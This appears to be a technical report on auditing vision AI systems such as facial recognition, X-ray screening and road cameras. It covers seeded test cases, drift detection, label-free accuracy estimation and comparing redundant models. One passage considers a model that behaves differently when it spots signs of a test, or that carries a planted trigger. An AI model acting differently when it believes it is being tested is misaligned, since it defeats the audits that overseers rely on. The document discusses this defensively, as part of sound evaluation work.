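The UK's National Physical Laboratory has used seeded cases to test the live facial recognition software that police use on the street. The software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police are looking for, and alerts officers if the similarity score is above a threshold.

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes a test at five police deployments in July and August 2022, four in central London and one in Cardiff. A laboratory sent volunteers into the crowd, most of them from agencies for actors and extras and some of them police cadets. They walked repeatedly past the cameras, and staff scanned a barcode on each person's badge after every pass. The police saved the video, and the laboratory later ran it through the software with the volunteers' photographs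 on the watchlist. The volunteers were not on the live watchlist because alerts about them would have interrupted the police operation.

Mansfield tested NEC's NeoFace, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using. In March 2026 the National Physical Laboratory published *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition*, a test of a competing product on the same footage. It covered 401 consenting people aged 12 to 76. The laboratory had asked each person to make ten walks, and they made 3,988 in total.

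The watchlist contained about 180,000 police custody photographs as well as the volunteers' own. To measure false alerts, the laboratory ran the videos again without the volunteers' photographs, so that any alert about a volunteer had to be wrong. It discarded alerts about the rest of the crowd because it did not know who those people were. The software ran at a low threshold and recorded its scores, which allowed the laboratory to calculate results for every higher threshold:

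| Threshold | Walks recognised | False alerts in 3,988 walks | Expected false alerts with 18,000 faces on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | below 1 in 20,000 |

The laboratory calculated the last column by dividing the observed rate by ten, because a watchlist with a tenth as many photographs gives the software a tenth as many opportunities to make a false match. At threshold 55, which police have used in some deployments, a crowd of 38,000 like the one on the busiest day would produce about seven false alerts.

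At that threshold, the share of walks recognised ranged from 84 per cent on Oxford Street on 7 July to 93 per cent at Piccadilly Circus on 28 July. NeoFace also recognised 89 per cent overall, at its own default threshold, but its lowest share was 83 per cent on 16 July, when Oxford Street was most crowded. It recognised 90 per cent on 7 July, the other model's worst day. An auditor therefore can't assume that conditions that are hard for one model are hard for another.

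Mansfield partly explained the poor result on 16 July by the volunteers' height. NeoFace recognised those shorter than 170 centimetres on 77 per cent of their walks that day and taller ones on 91 per cent, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of the shorter volunteers.

The seeds also exposed a badly configured camera. Extreme heat in Cardiff made the original cameras fail, and the police installed a replacement without the usual adjustments. When Mansfield replayed the video, the software recognised far fewer volunteers after the change. Their faces were smaller in the new picture and turned further from the camera. Adjusting the face-detection settings restored the earlier accuracy, so the published figure of 94 per cent for Cardiff applies to the corrected settings. If the volunteers had been on a live watchlist, the operators could have noticed the problem that afternoon.

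### What ten walks by one person are worth

Ten walks by one person, like video frames from the same clip, provide less information than ten independent walks, because the system may fail to recognise someone in a sunhat on most of them. If all 3,988 walks had been independent, the standard error of the 89.3 per cent would have been about 0.5 percentage points. The laboratory calculated a recognition rate for each person and estimated the standard error from the variation between people, which gave 0.9 points, so the walks provided about as much information as 1,200 independent ones.

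More walks by the same people would have reduced the standard error very little. It would have fallen only to about 0.8 points with 100 walks each instead of ten, but to 0.5 points with nearly 4,000 people making one walk each.

The problem is worse for false alerts. All seven at threshold 55 came from three people, and the published averages imply that one woman triggered five of them, on about half of her walks. She presumably resembles someone in the custody photographs. More walks by her would have produced more false alerts, but the laboratory still could not have told how many people in a crowd are like her. If she had not volunteered, the laboratory would have counted two false alerts and estimated a rate of about 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 5,700.

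Volunteers who came on the same day also shared weather, crowd and camera position, and there were only five days. If these were a random sample of possible days, a 95 per cent range for the result on a sixth day would be about 77 to 100 per cent. An auditor with a limited budget should spread the test cases over many people, places and dates.

### The officer on the "blue list"

Police also use a much smaller seeded test during deployments. According to Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*, they put an officer working in the area on a "blue list". The software looks for matches to that officer, so operators can check regularly that it still works, much as hospital staff test a scanner with an object of known composition.

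The check covers the whole pipeline, from the lens to the alert, and produces a result within seconds. It should reveal a dead camera or a watchlist that failed to load, but it can't measure sensitivity because it uses only one face. It is also slow to reveal a partial failure. Suppose the chance of recognising the officer fell from 90 to 60 per cent. Even if each pass were independent, the chance of five successful passes in a row would be 59 per cent before the fall and 8 per cent after it, so a single missed pass would prove very little. Using several officers of different heights, some wearing glasses or hats, would make the check more informative.

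### Fictional threats in airport X-rays

Airports have much more experience with seeded cases, which they use to test baggage screeners. In threat image projection, software selects 1 to 4 per cent of passengers' bags and merges an item into the X-ray image of each, drawn from a library of images of guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items. When a screener suspects a threat and presses a button, the software immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the image again with the item removed; otherwise, staff inspect the bag.

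The score is the share of fictional threats that the screener finds. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) examined almost 1.2 million insertions shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. To learn how many insertions it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones, they estimated the scores' reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance. They repeatedly split each screener's results at random into two halves and calculated how closely the two sets of scores agreed.

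Chance affects screeners' scores because some screeners get easy items in tidy bags while others get hard ones, and because each insertion can only be a hit or a miss. The score of a screener who finds 80 per cent of threats will typically vary by 8 percentage points with 25 insertions and by 4 points with 100. Roughly 100 insertions per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which psychologists consider the minimum for a first comparison. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

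If a test with reliability r becomes k times as long, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a new reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Going from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore takes almost four times as many insertions. In the first half-year, the airport would have needed 93 per screener for 0.7 and 357 for 0.9. By the eighth half-year, those numbers had risen to 189 and 728, because most screeners were scoring so highly that their scores hardly differed. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become better at the job or had learned to recognise the items in the library.

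The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags. In 1,184 of these covert tests, screeners found 79 per cent of the items, a lower rate than for the fictional ones. Screeners whose projection scores were one standard deviation higher had almost 50 per cent higher odds of finding the real item. Projection scores are therefore useful for comparing screeners, but a score of 90 per cent does not mean that a screener would find 90 per cent of real threats.

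Some of the threats that software inserts into X-ray images of baggage look wrong. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 such images. The screeners judged that 24 per cent contained artefacts, which are visible errors in how the software combined the images. For example, a bomb might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an odd angle among neatly packed belongings. They judged that 26 per cent showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. In all, 34 per cent had at least one of these faults. The faults were more common when the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray (65 per cent) than to a bag (8 per cent).

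### When the test subject is software

Threat image projection also gives screeners feedback and helps keep them alert, since people overlook targets more often when they are rare. Software does not need to be kept alert, and feedback could spoil the test. If the operator retrains a model on the seeds it missed, the model may learn to recognize those seeds without getting better at finding real targets.

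Airports need 100 insertions to compare one screener with another, but that figure doesn't carry over to software either. An auditor of a vision system mainly wants to know the model's actual sensitivity, and can pool seeds from all the cameras that use it. With 400 independent seeds and a sensitivity of about 90 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 3 percentage points either side of the estimate. Each camera still needs a few seeds, because a good model can fail behind a badly installed lens, as happened in Cardiff.

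The test images should also vary in target, background, angle and lighting. Most vision models give the same answer every time they process the same file, so sending one image 400 times amounts to a single test.

Recorded test cases are particularly useful when the software changes, because the auditor can run the old and new versions on the same cases and examine every case where their results differ. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) reused its 2022 recordings to evaluate a face-recognition algorithm from the company Idemia for the Home Office. In Victoria, recorded test cases could have shown whether the change Jenoptik tried on two cameras in March 2024 affected the miss rate.

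Artefacts are a bigger problem with software than with people. The screeners in the 2022 study rarely noticed errors in the colour, resolution or edges of inserted items, but a model may respond to pixel differences that no person can see. It could then detect pasted guns by the traces of pasting and still miss real ones. To check for this, an auditor can use the same tool to paste harmless objects, such as hairdryers, into other images. If the model flags these more often than real hairdryers, it is reacting to the pasting, and its score on the guns is too high.

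A model could also behave differently when an image contains signs of a test, either because someone built it to or because it learned to in training. The volunteers in the 2022 recordings wore distinctive lanyards, which are often visible in the images of their faces. There is no evidence that any of the software used this cue. But each reuse of the same footage increases the risk that a supplier will obtain it and tune its product to it. Auditors should hide identifying marks, keep some cases that no supplier has seen, and not tell the operator when tests will happen. Even then, seeds will reveal a planted behaviour only if they happen to contain its trigger.

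### Seeds that are easier than real targets

Two tests of the facial recognition software used by police in Essex, a county in eastern England, show how much the choice of test cases can matter. The force uses Corsight's algorithm at threshold 55, at which the National Physical Laboratory measured 89 per cent recognition. University of Cambridge researchers tested the system on the street, where 188 actors walked past cameras on police vans in operation in Chelmsford, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that, at the same threshold, the system recognised 50.7 per cent of the people on the watchlist.

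A gap of almost 40 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. Essex Police took both results to a committee that advises the county's public services on data ethics. In ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), the committee suggested that the force plan regular tests of the algorithm and bring the two research teams together to explain the gap.

Several features of the laboratory's test probably made recognition easier. All five days were bright and sunny, so the test did not cover rain, winter clothing or darkness. The volunteers' watchlist photographs were sharp, well lit and taken on the same day as their walks, whereas the police may have only an old photograph of a wanted person. Mansfield acknowledged that recent photographs are likely to improve recognition. Staff had also told the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera, although real passers-by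 often do. But compression had visibly damaged some of the saved video, which may have lowered the score. None of this establishes why the Cambridge result was so much lower. The cameras, their positions, the software version or the actors' behaviour could also have contributed.

The difference affects how the police set the threshold. Essex Police reported that the Cambridge researchers suggested going below 55. In *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the force describes contrary advice from Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser. Using the laboratory's figures, he said that lowering the threshold to 51 would raise the recognition rate by 1.7 percentage points, which would not necessarily justify a 0.23-point rise in false alarms. The force kept the threshold at 55. But a system that misses half of the people on its watchlist might gain much more from a lower threshold than one that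 misses a tenth, and replayed video from London and Cardiff cannot show how much it would gain in Essex.

The force paused its deployments after receiving the Cambridge results and has since resumed them. Biometric Update later reported 173 alerts in 22 deployments. If all the alerts were correct, people on the watchlist would have walked past unrecognised about 21 times at the laboratory's recognition rate, or about 168 times at the Cambridge rate. The deployment records on the force's website list alerts, incorrect alerts and faces seen, but not misses.

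### Physical, composited and replayed seeds

Auditors can insert a test case, or seed, at different points in the pipeline. A physical seed is a real person or object in front of the sensor. A composited seed is a real image to which software has added a target. A replayed seed is an earlier recording that the auditor feeds to the model.

| | Physical | Composited | Replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Actors in Chelmsford | Fictional threats in X-rays | Volunteers filmed in 2022 |
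| Parts of the pipeline tested | All, including the camera | Only the steps after insertion | Only the steps after insertion |
| Why seeds may be too easy | Actors may cooperate too well | Targets may be in obvious places | The original actors or photographs may have been too good |
| Weather and lighting | Those on the test day | Those in the current images, if the target is adjusted to match | Those on the recording day |
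| Artefacts | None from editing | Pasted edges, odd positions | Compression |
| How a model might recognise a test | Badges, repeated visits | Traces of editing | Familiar footage |
| Cost of another 1,000 cases | High | Low | Low, if recordings exist |

Airports can avoid some of the faults of compositing by preparing complete images of bags with threats inside and rejecting any that look unrealistic. These images don't work where screeners can see the actual bag, because the two wouldn't match. Software that receives only images doesn't have this problem, although it might detect a mismatch if another camera also shows the bag.

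For a road camera, an auditor could use composited seeds to cover many kinds of phone, hand position and windscreen reflection, and replay a fixed set of recordings after every software update. A smaller number of physical seeds, driven past each trailer in summer and winter, by day and by night, would show whether the scores from the composites and replays can be trusted. If the camera catches 95 per cent of the composited phones but only 70 per cent of the dummy phones in real cars, the auditor should estimate misses from the 70 per cent figure and find out what the composited images lack.

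## Estimating accuracy and detecting change without labels

People can label only a small share of a camera's images, but the software processes all of them. It can record scores and other measurements even for images that nobody is allowed to view or that the system is about to delete. Auditors use these records for drift detection, which checks whether the incoming images have changed, and for label-free estimates, which use model outputs and unlabelled images to estimate whether the model has become less accurate. The two results often differ, because a model may stay accurate on unfamiliar images or fail on images that look much like the old ones.

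### Three kinds of shift

In covariate shift, the mix of images changes, but any given image is as likely as before to show a target. If a road authority moves its camera trailers from city streets to a motorway, the cameras photograph more lorries, but a picture of a hand holding a phone still shows an offence. If x is the image and y the ground truth, p(x) changes but p(y | x), the probability of each label given the image, stays the same.

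In label shift, the prevalence of targets, p(y), changes, but the appearance of targets and non-targets, p(x | y), stays the same. For example, after a publicity campaign, half as many drivers might use phones, but those who still do hold them the same way as before.

In concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same image needs a different label. In the earlier example, a new law against phones resting on a driver's knee causes concept shift.

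### Testing whether the images have changed

A drift test compares recent images with a reference window, a set of images from a period when the model worked well. Two photographs of the same road can differ in almost every pixel, so the software first reduces each image to a list of numbers, called features, and compares those. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tried two ways of computing features for chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario. One used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses images, to turn each X-ray into 512 numbers. The other used the diagnostic model's own scores for 14 findings.

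The next step is a two-sample test, which measures how surprising the difference between the windows would be if nothing had changed. A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a similarity function that equals 1 for two images with identical features and approaches 0 as the features move apart:

MMD² = (average similarity within the reference window) + (average similarity within the new window) − 2 × (average similarity between the windows).

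If nothing has changed, images from different windows resemble each other about as much as images from the same window, and the result is close to zero. If the average similarities are 0.60 and 0.62 within the two windows and 0.52 between them, the result is 0.18.

To test whether 0.18 is large, the software shuffles the images. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, pooled 200 reference images with 200 new ones, split the 400 at random into two groups of 200 and recalculated the MMD. They did this 999 times. If b of the shuffled results are at least as large as the original MMD, the p-value is (1 + b)/1,000.

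Small windows can miss large changes. Kore and colleagues added extra male patients to the new window to find out when their test would detect the change. With 500 images in each window, the p-value never fell below 0.1. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 once the extra men made up 40 per cent of the new window. A small hospital may need months to take 4,000 X-rays. Victoria's road cameras discard images of about 33,000 vehicles a day, and a test on that many images can detect a change in the weather that doesn't affect the model's performance.

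### Control charts

An operator that runs a test every day and raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05 will get a false alarm about every 20 days. It may also be slow to notice a small but lasting change. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart deals with this by adding up small deviations. If z is the day's drift measurement, expressed in standard deviations above its normal average, the running total S is

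S today = max(0, S yesterday + z − a),

where a is an allowance, often 0.5. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold, h. On normal days the allowance pulls the total back towards zero. If the measurement rises permanently by one standard deviation, the total grows by about 0.5 a day. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study that used CUSUM in this way to track the MMD of COVID-19 audio recordings.

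A higher threshold reduces false alarms but increases the delay. With an allowance of 0.5 and independent, normally distributed daily measurements, the averages are approximately:

| Threshold h | Time between false alarms | Delay after a rise of 1 standard deviation | Delay after a rise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 months | 8 days | 27 days |
| 6 | 7 years | 12 days | 51 days |
| 8 | 52 years | 16 days | 84 days |

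A chart that uses each day's measurement alone, with a limit of three standard deviations, would take about 44 days to detect a rise of one standard deviation. But CUSUM charts on real cameras would give more false alarms than the table shows, because a rainy week raises the measurement on several consecutive days. An operator with a chart for each of 100 cameras would also get about two false alarms a week at a threshold of 4.

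*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) simulated a hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day. When the share of unusual images rose from at most 1 per cent to 2–4 per cent, a CUSUM chart detected the change after one day, while a chart of daily averages was less effective. In a second test, CUSUM also detected a change in patient demographics quickly, but it had already raised several false alarms.

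*KAISEN* (2026) tested thresholds of 4, 6 and 8 standard deviations on models that predict clinical risk. Stricter thresholds gave fewer false alarms but detected drift later and missed some drifts. The average delay leaves out missed drifts, so it makes a strict threshold look better than it is. The paper recommends no default threshold. An operator should first decide how many false alarms its staff can handle, then set the threshold using data from its own normal operation.

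### Harmless alarms and silent failures

When COVID-19 reached Ontario in 2020, the X-rays changed in ways radiologists could easily see. Kore and colleagues' most sensitive test, which combined the autoencoder's features with the model's scores, flagged the change after a delay. But the model's average AUROC across the findings hardly changed. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random image with a finding higher than a random image without it. The model could have become worse at detecting a single finding without much change in the average, but the alarm alone was not evidence that it had become worse.

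The last layer of a neural network converts features into scores and ignores some combinations of features. Badea and colleagues altered the features of 2,000 X-rays only along these ignored combinations. The change was harmless because it left every score the same except for rounding errors. A drift test on the features still raised an alarm in all six trials, while a test on the scores raised no alarms.

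They also found harmful changes that the feature test missed. On two other networks, they added a constant to the scores for every image, and the four larger additions made the predicted probabilities less accurate. The score test detected all four of these harmful changes, but the feature test detected none. The result depended on the network, since the feature test had detected 83 per cent of such changes on the original two.

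Monitoring the model's scores is not always better either. Badea and colleagues damaged X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them, and used each drift measurement to predict how much the damage would hurt the model's performance. The average change in the model's probabilities best predicted how far those probabilities would move from the truth. But it predicted the loss in AUROC less accurately than simply using the average loss from other kinds of damage.

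The same drift alarm can coincide with a change in a model's performance on one finding but not on another in the same X-rays. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) compared a drift score with a model's AUROC over time. When the score was above the alarm threshold, AUROC stayed within its normal range only 5 per cent of the time for an enlarged heart, but all of the time for a collapsed lung.

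Failures are more likely to go unnoticed when the target is rare. The example camera from the first section flags 90 per cent of offenders and 5 per cent of everybody else, on a road where 1 per cent of drivers offend. If a popular new type of phone halved the camera's sensitivity, the share of vehicles flagged would only fall from 5.85 to 5.4 per cent, which better driving or different weather could also explain. A drift test on all the images would probably not detect the change, because at most 1 image in 100 shows an offence.

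### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Many models give each answer a probability, called the model's confidence. If a model is calibrated, these probabilities match how often its answers are correct, so about 900 of 1,000 answers with a confidence of 0.9 should be correct. The model's average confidence then equals its accuracy.

A road camera's operator can estimate how many offences the model missed by adding up the model's offence probabilities for all discarded images. If the average probability for the 26.8 million vehicles whose images were discarded in Victoria were 0.001, the estimate would be 26,800 misses. The operator would only have to store the probabilities, so it could make this estimate after deleting the images. But if the model gave an average probability of 0.0001 when the true figure was 0.001, the estimate would be ten times too low.

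*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) estimates a model's accuracy on unlabelled images by using labelled images to choose a confidence threshold. Suppose people label 2,000 images and find that the model is right about 1,900 of them. If the model's confidence is above 0.88 on 1,900 of the 2,000 images, the threshold is 0.88. Next month, the model's confidence exceeds 0.88 on 9,100 of 10,000 unlabelled images, so its estimated accuracy is 91 per cent. The model will be wrong about some images above the threshold and right about some below it, but the estimate is correct as long as these two groups are the same size.

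A simpler alternative subtracts any fall in average confidence from the old accuracy. If the old accuracy was 95 per cent and average confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.95, the estimate would be 92 per cent.

An auditor who cares about misses can fit a separate threshold for the discarded images. *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) does this for negative results in chest X-rays. If a labelled sample of 30,000 discards contains 30 misses, the auditor sets the threshold so that 30 images fall below it. If 75 of the next 30,000 discards fall below it, the auditor estimates 75 misses. The sampling error in the original 30 also carries over to this estimate.

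Accuracy estimates from Garg and colleagues' fitted threshold were off by an average of only 0.8 percentage points on new versions of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, compared with 6.0 for estimates from average confidence. The threshold did much worse when the new images showed unfamiliar varieties of familiar things. In a collection of animals, its average error was 4.2 points for varieties the model had trained on and 11.4 for new ones. In a collection of objects, the error rose from 10.3 to 18.3. A new type of phone could cause the same problem on the road, because a model can be very confident that the device is not a phone.

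### Reusing old labels

Importance weighting keeps the old labels but changes how much each one counts. Every labelled image gets the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

and the estimated error rate is the average of the weight times the error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose a model errs on 2 per cent of daytime images and 10 per cent of night-time images. If 90 per cent of the labelled images are from daytime, its overall error rate is 2.8 per cent. If the share of night-time images then rises from 10 to 40 per cent, each labelled night-time image gets a weight of 4 and each daytime image a weight of 0.67. The estimated error rate becomes 5.2 per cent.

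These weights suit covariate shift. For label shift, the weights depend on whether an image contains a target, and the auditor must first estimate how common targets are in the new images. Neither kind of weighting helps after the first snowfall if the labelled set contains no snowy images.

Class-wise calibration corrects confidence separately for each answer the model gives. Suppose a camera model answers "no offence" for 900 of 1,000 labelled images, with an average confidence of 98 per cent, and is right 97 per cent of the time. It answers "offence" for the other 100 with an average confidence of 90 per cent, but is right only 60 per cent of the time. Overall, its confidence is 3.9 points too high. Subtracting 3.9 points from every confidence score would imply that 5.9 per cent of the "no offence" answers are wrong, almost twice the true 3 per cent, and that 86.1 per cent of the "offence"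 answers are right, far above the true 60 per cent. Class-wise calibration instead subtracts 1 point from the "no offence" scores and 30 from the "offence" scores.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, October 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that applies this idea to several kinds of confidence score and averages three of the resulting estimates. Li and colleagues tested it on a skin-lesion classifier, using images from seven collections that the classifier had not trained on. Raw average confidence differed from actual accuracy by 20.8 percentage points on average. A single fitted threshold reduced the error to 8.3 points, a separate threshold for each class to 6.0, and the full tool to 3.9.

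Sensitivity is harder to estimate than accuracy. Across three classification tasks, MOVAL's estimates were off by an average of 3.1 points for accuracy but 15.8 points for sensitivity. A tool that estimates accuracy well could therefore mislead an auditor who wants to know how many targets a camera misses.

### Testing the estimates on chest X-rays

Flühmann and colleagues used three large collections of chest X-rays to train models to recognise three conditions, then applied each model to all three collections. Accuracy estimates made without labels were off by about 0.7 percentage points on average when the new X-rays came from the collection the model had trained on, and by about 5 points when they came from the other collections.

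An estimate that is off by 5 percentage points might be acceptable when choosing between hospital models, but it would be useless in Victoria. If the estimated share of correct discards were off by 5 points, the estimated number of misses would be off by 1.3 million vehicles, seven times the number of fines. The errors might be smaller for rarer targets, but they would have to be below 0.1 points to distinguish a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000.

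The researchers also created shifts deliberately. They added white bars mainly to X-rays that showed fluid around the lungs, so the model learned to rely on the bars. When they made the bars a less reliable sign of fluid in the test images, the estimates of accuracy fell, but by less than the model's actual accuracy did. All the methods also performed poorly when the share of patients with fluid moved away from the original 38 per cent. This is a concern for road cameras, whose operators hope that what the cameras detect will become less common.

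### Judging an object detector by its consistency

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds, so an auditor can check whether the boxes stay in place when the image changes slightly. The Cumulative Consensus Score, which Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative Consensus Score*, proposed, works in four steps:

1. The software makes nine versions of an image with small changes in brightness, contrast, blur, noise, sharpness or colour, and runs the detector on each.
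2. For every pair of versions, it measures how much the boxes overlap. The measure is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and any overlap of 0.5 or less counts as zero.
3. It matches each box with at most one box in the other version and averages the overlaps of the matched boxes.
4. It averages the results over all pairs of versions. A pair scores zero if no boxes match.

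The score is meant for comparing two detectors. Manoharan and colleagues checked it on 1,000 street images against the F1 score, which combines predictive value and sensitivity and requires labels. They counted only the 130 images on which both scores ranked one detector clearly higher, and the scores agreed on 95 per cent of those. When they compared a barely trained detector with a well-trained one, the scores agreed on 73 per cent of 217 images. Average confidence agreed with F1 on only 55 per cent of the images counted in the first comparison.

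A simplified formula from the same paper explains the weakness of the idea. If a detector is right about each version independently with probability p, two versions agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

This is 0.82 whether a detector is right 90 per cent of the time or 10 per cent. The actual score is zero for an image in which the detector consistently finds nothing, so it doesn't reward a detector for finding nothing every time. But an image with nothing to find, like almost every image from a phone-detection camera, also gets zero. A detector that mistakes a wallet for a phone in all nine versions of an image gets a high score.

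### Why every method needs an assumption

Suppose 500 of 100,000 discarded images show a phone resting on the driver's knee. None of the 500 is a miss if this is legal, but all of them are if a new law forbids it. A label-free method uses only the new images, the model's scores and last year's labelled images. These are identical in both cases, so the method has to give the same estimate in both. An estimate of no misses is off by 500 if the law has changed, and an estimate of 250 is off by 250 either way. Collecting more images does not help, because they would also be identical in both cases.

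Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without restrictions on the model, an auditor can determine its accuracy on new images only if the old data, the new images and the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible p(y | x).

An operator would presumably know about a new law, but the problem also arises with less obvious changes. Suppose the example camera, with its sensitivity of 90 per cent, starts flagging twice as many vehicles, 11,700 out of 100,000 instead of 5,850. The cause could be covariate shift, in which more images look suspicious but flagged and discarded vehicles are each as likely as before to involve an offence. The camera would then miss about 94 offenders. The cause could also be label shift, in which more drivers are offending and the camera still catches 90 per cent of them. It would then miss about 790.

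Reviewers could tell these two explanations apart by checking the alarms, since 15 per cent would be correct in the first case and 61 per cent in the second, but they would have to label each alarm they checked as correct or false.

Each method therefore depends on an assumption that the unlabelled images cannot confirm:

| Method | Assumption | How it could fail on a road camera |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Probabilities are still right on average | The model is overconfident at night |
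| Fall in confidence | Accuracy falls as much as confidence | The model confidently misses a new type of phone |
| Fitted threshold | As many images fall below the threshold as the model gets wrong | Fog lowers confidence but causes few errors |
| Weighting by image | Similar images have the same labels as before, and the labelled set covers every kind | A new law, or the first snow |
| Weighting by class | Offenders and other drivers look the same as before | Drivers start holding phones lower to avoid the camera |
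| Class-wise calibration | The correction for each answer still applies | A lens fault makes "no offence" answers less reliable |
| Consensus score | Wrong boxes move or disappear when the image changes slightly | The detector mistakes a wallet for a phone every time |

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that estimates based on agreement between models can also rise while the predictions are consistently wrong.

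A system could guard against both worlds by sending every doubtful image to a person. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies similar caution in models that may give several possible answers. It proves that a label-free rule reliable in both of two such worlds has to give more answers than necessary in one of them. For the camera, that would mean sending images of phones on knees for review even where this is legal. New labels can remove the ambiguity, but halving the permitted error takes about four times as many labels.

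### When the traffic and the camera change together

If a road camera's images become darker, there may be more traffic at night, or the infrared flash may be failing. In the first case, an auditor should give labelled night-time images more weight. In the second, the auditor should artificially darken the labelled images and run the model on them again. The wrong correction can make the accuracy estimate worse than no correction would.

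In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (October 2026), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues tested importance weighting on a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. When the simulated customers used the service less, importance weighting misjudged the model's F1 score by 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming that nothing had changed. The researchers then simulated a fault that recorded no activity for half the customers. Importance weighting treated these customers as inactive and misjudged the score by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change. When both changes happened together, importance weighting was again less accurate than assuming no change.

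They reproduce both changes on old, labelled data. They apply the known fault to the old records, then weight those records to match the current customers, using only information that the fault did not affect. When customer data were missing, the average error in estimated accuracy was 3.0 percentage points with this method, compared with 4.9 with importance weighting. The combined method was usually the best across their datasets, but it failed to predict a sharp drop in performance in one week of a simulated deployment, when the share of customers leaving had almost doubled.

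Leest and colleagues tested their method on tabular data rather than images, and in most of their experiments they assumed that the operator had identified every fault. To try the method, a road authority would have to record the flash output, exposure and software version for each image, and keep a set of labelled images on which it could reproduce faults. Li and colleagues advise checking a small labelled sample when a shift may have changed how confidence relates to accuracy. For a camera that rarely misses anything, that sample would have to include several thousand discarded images.

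## Comparing redundant models, and the errors they share

If an operator cannot have several thousand discarded images labelled, it can run a second model on all of them and compare the two models' answers. When the models disagree, at least one is wrong, and software can count the disagreements without showing anyone an image. But the comparison does not detect cases where both models make the same mistake, and these are usually much more common than they would be if the models made errors independently.

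### What disagreement reveals

Suppose that models A and B each answer yes or no to whether an image shows an offence. If their answers differ, exactly one is wrong. If their answers match, both are right or both are wrong. Let e1 be A's error rate, e2 be B's, and e12 the share of images on which both err. A errs alone on e1 − e12 of the images and B errs alone on e2 − e12, so

disagreement = e1 + e2 − 2 × e12.

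Without labels, the operator knows only the left side. If each model errs on 5 per cent of images, the disagreement depends on how many of those errors coincide:

| Both err together on | Models disagree on |
|---|---|
| 0.25% (independent errors) | 9.5% |
| 2% | 6% |
| 4% | 2% |
| 5% (identical errors) | 0% |

Less disagreement between models can therefore mean more undetected errors. The pair that disagrees on 2 per cent of images makes 16 times as many joint errors as the independent pair. Two much better models, each erring independently on 1 per cent of images, would also disagree on about 2 per cent, so the operator could not tell the good pair from the bad one by the disagreement rate alone.

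High disagreement is more informative than low disagreement. The two models' error rates must add up to at least the rate at which they disagree, so the worse model's error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. If two models disagree on 9.5 per cent of images, one of them is wrong on at least 4.75 per cent, though the bound does not identify which one. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, prove a similar bound for models that list the positions of many objects in an image.

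If people check the alarms from both models, the operator can also try to estimate how many targets both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next. Suppose reviewers confirm 900 offences flagged by A and 800 flagged by B, of which 720 are the same. B found 80 per cent of A's offences. If it also found 80 per cent of all the others, there were

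900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000 offences,

of which the two models together found 980 and missed 20.

This estimate is far too low if the models tend to miss the same drivers. Suppose there are 1,000 offences, and A and B still find 900 and 800 of them, but 780 of those are found by both. The formula now gives a total of 923 offences and estimates that both models missed 3, when they actually missed 80.

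### Working out accuracy from three models

An auditor can work out the accuracy of three models from how often they agree, if the models err independently and each errs equally often on images with and without a target. Suppose A, B and C are right on 95, 90 and 85 per cent of images. A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86 per cent of images. A and C agree on 81.5 per cent, and B and C on 78 per cent.

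An auditor who knows only these agreement rates can work backwards. Let p be a model's accuracy and q = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. If a is the agreement rate between two models, independence implies that

2 × a − 1 = q of one model × q of the other.

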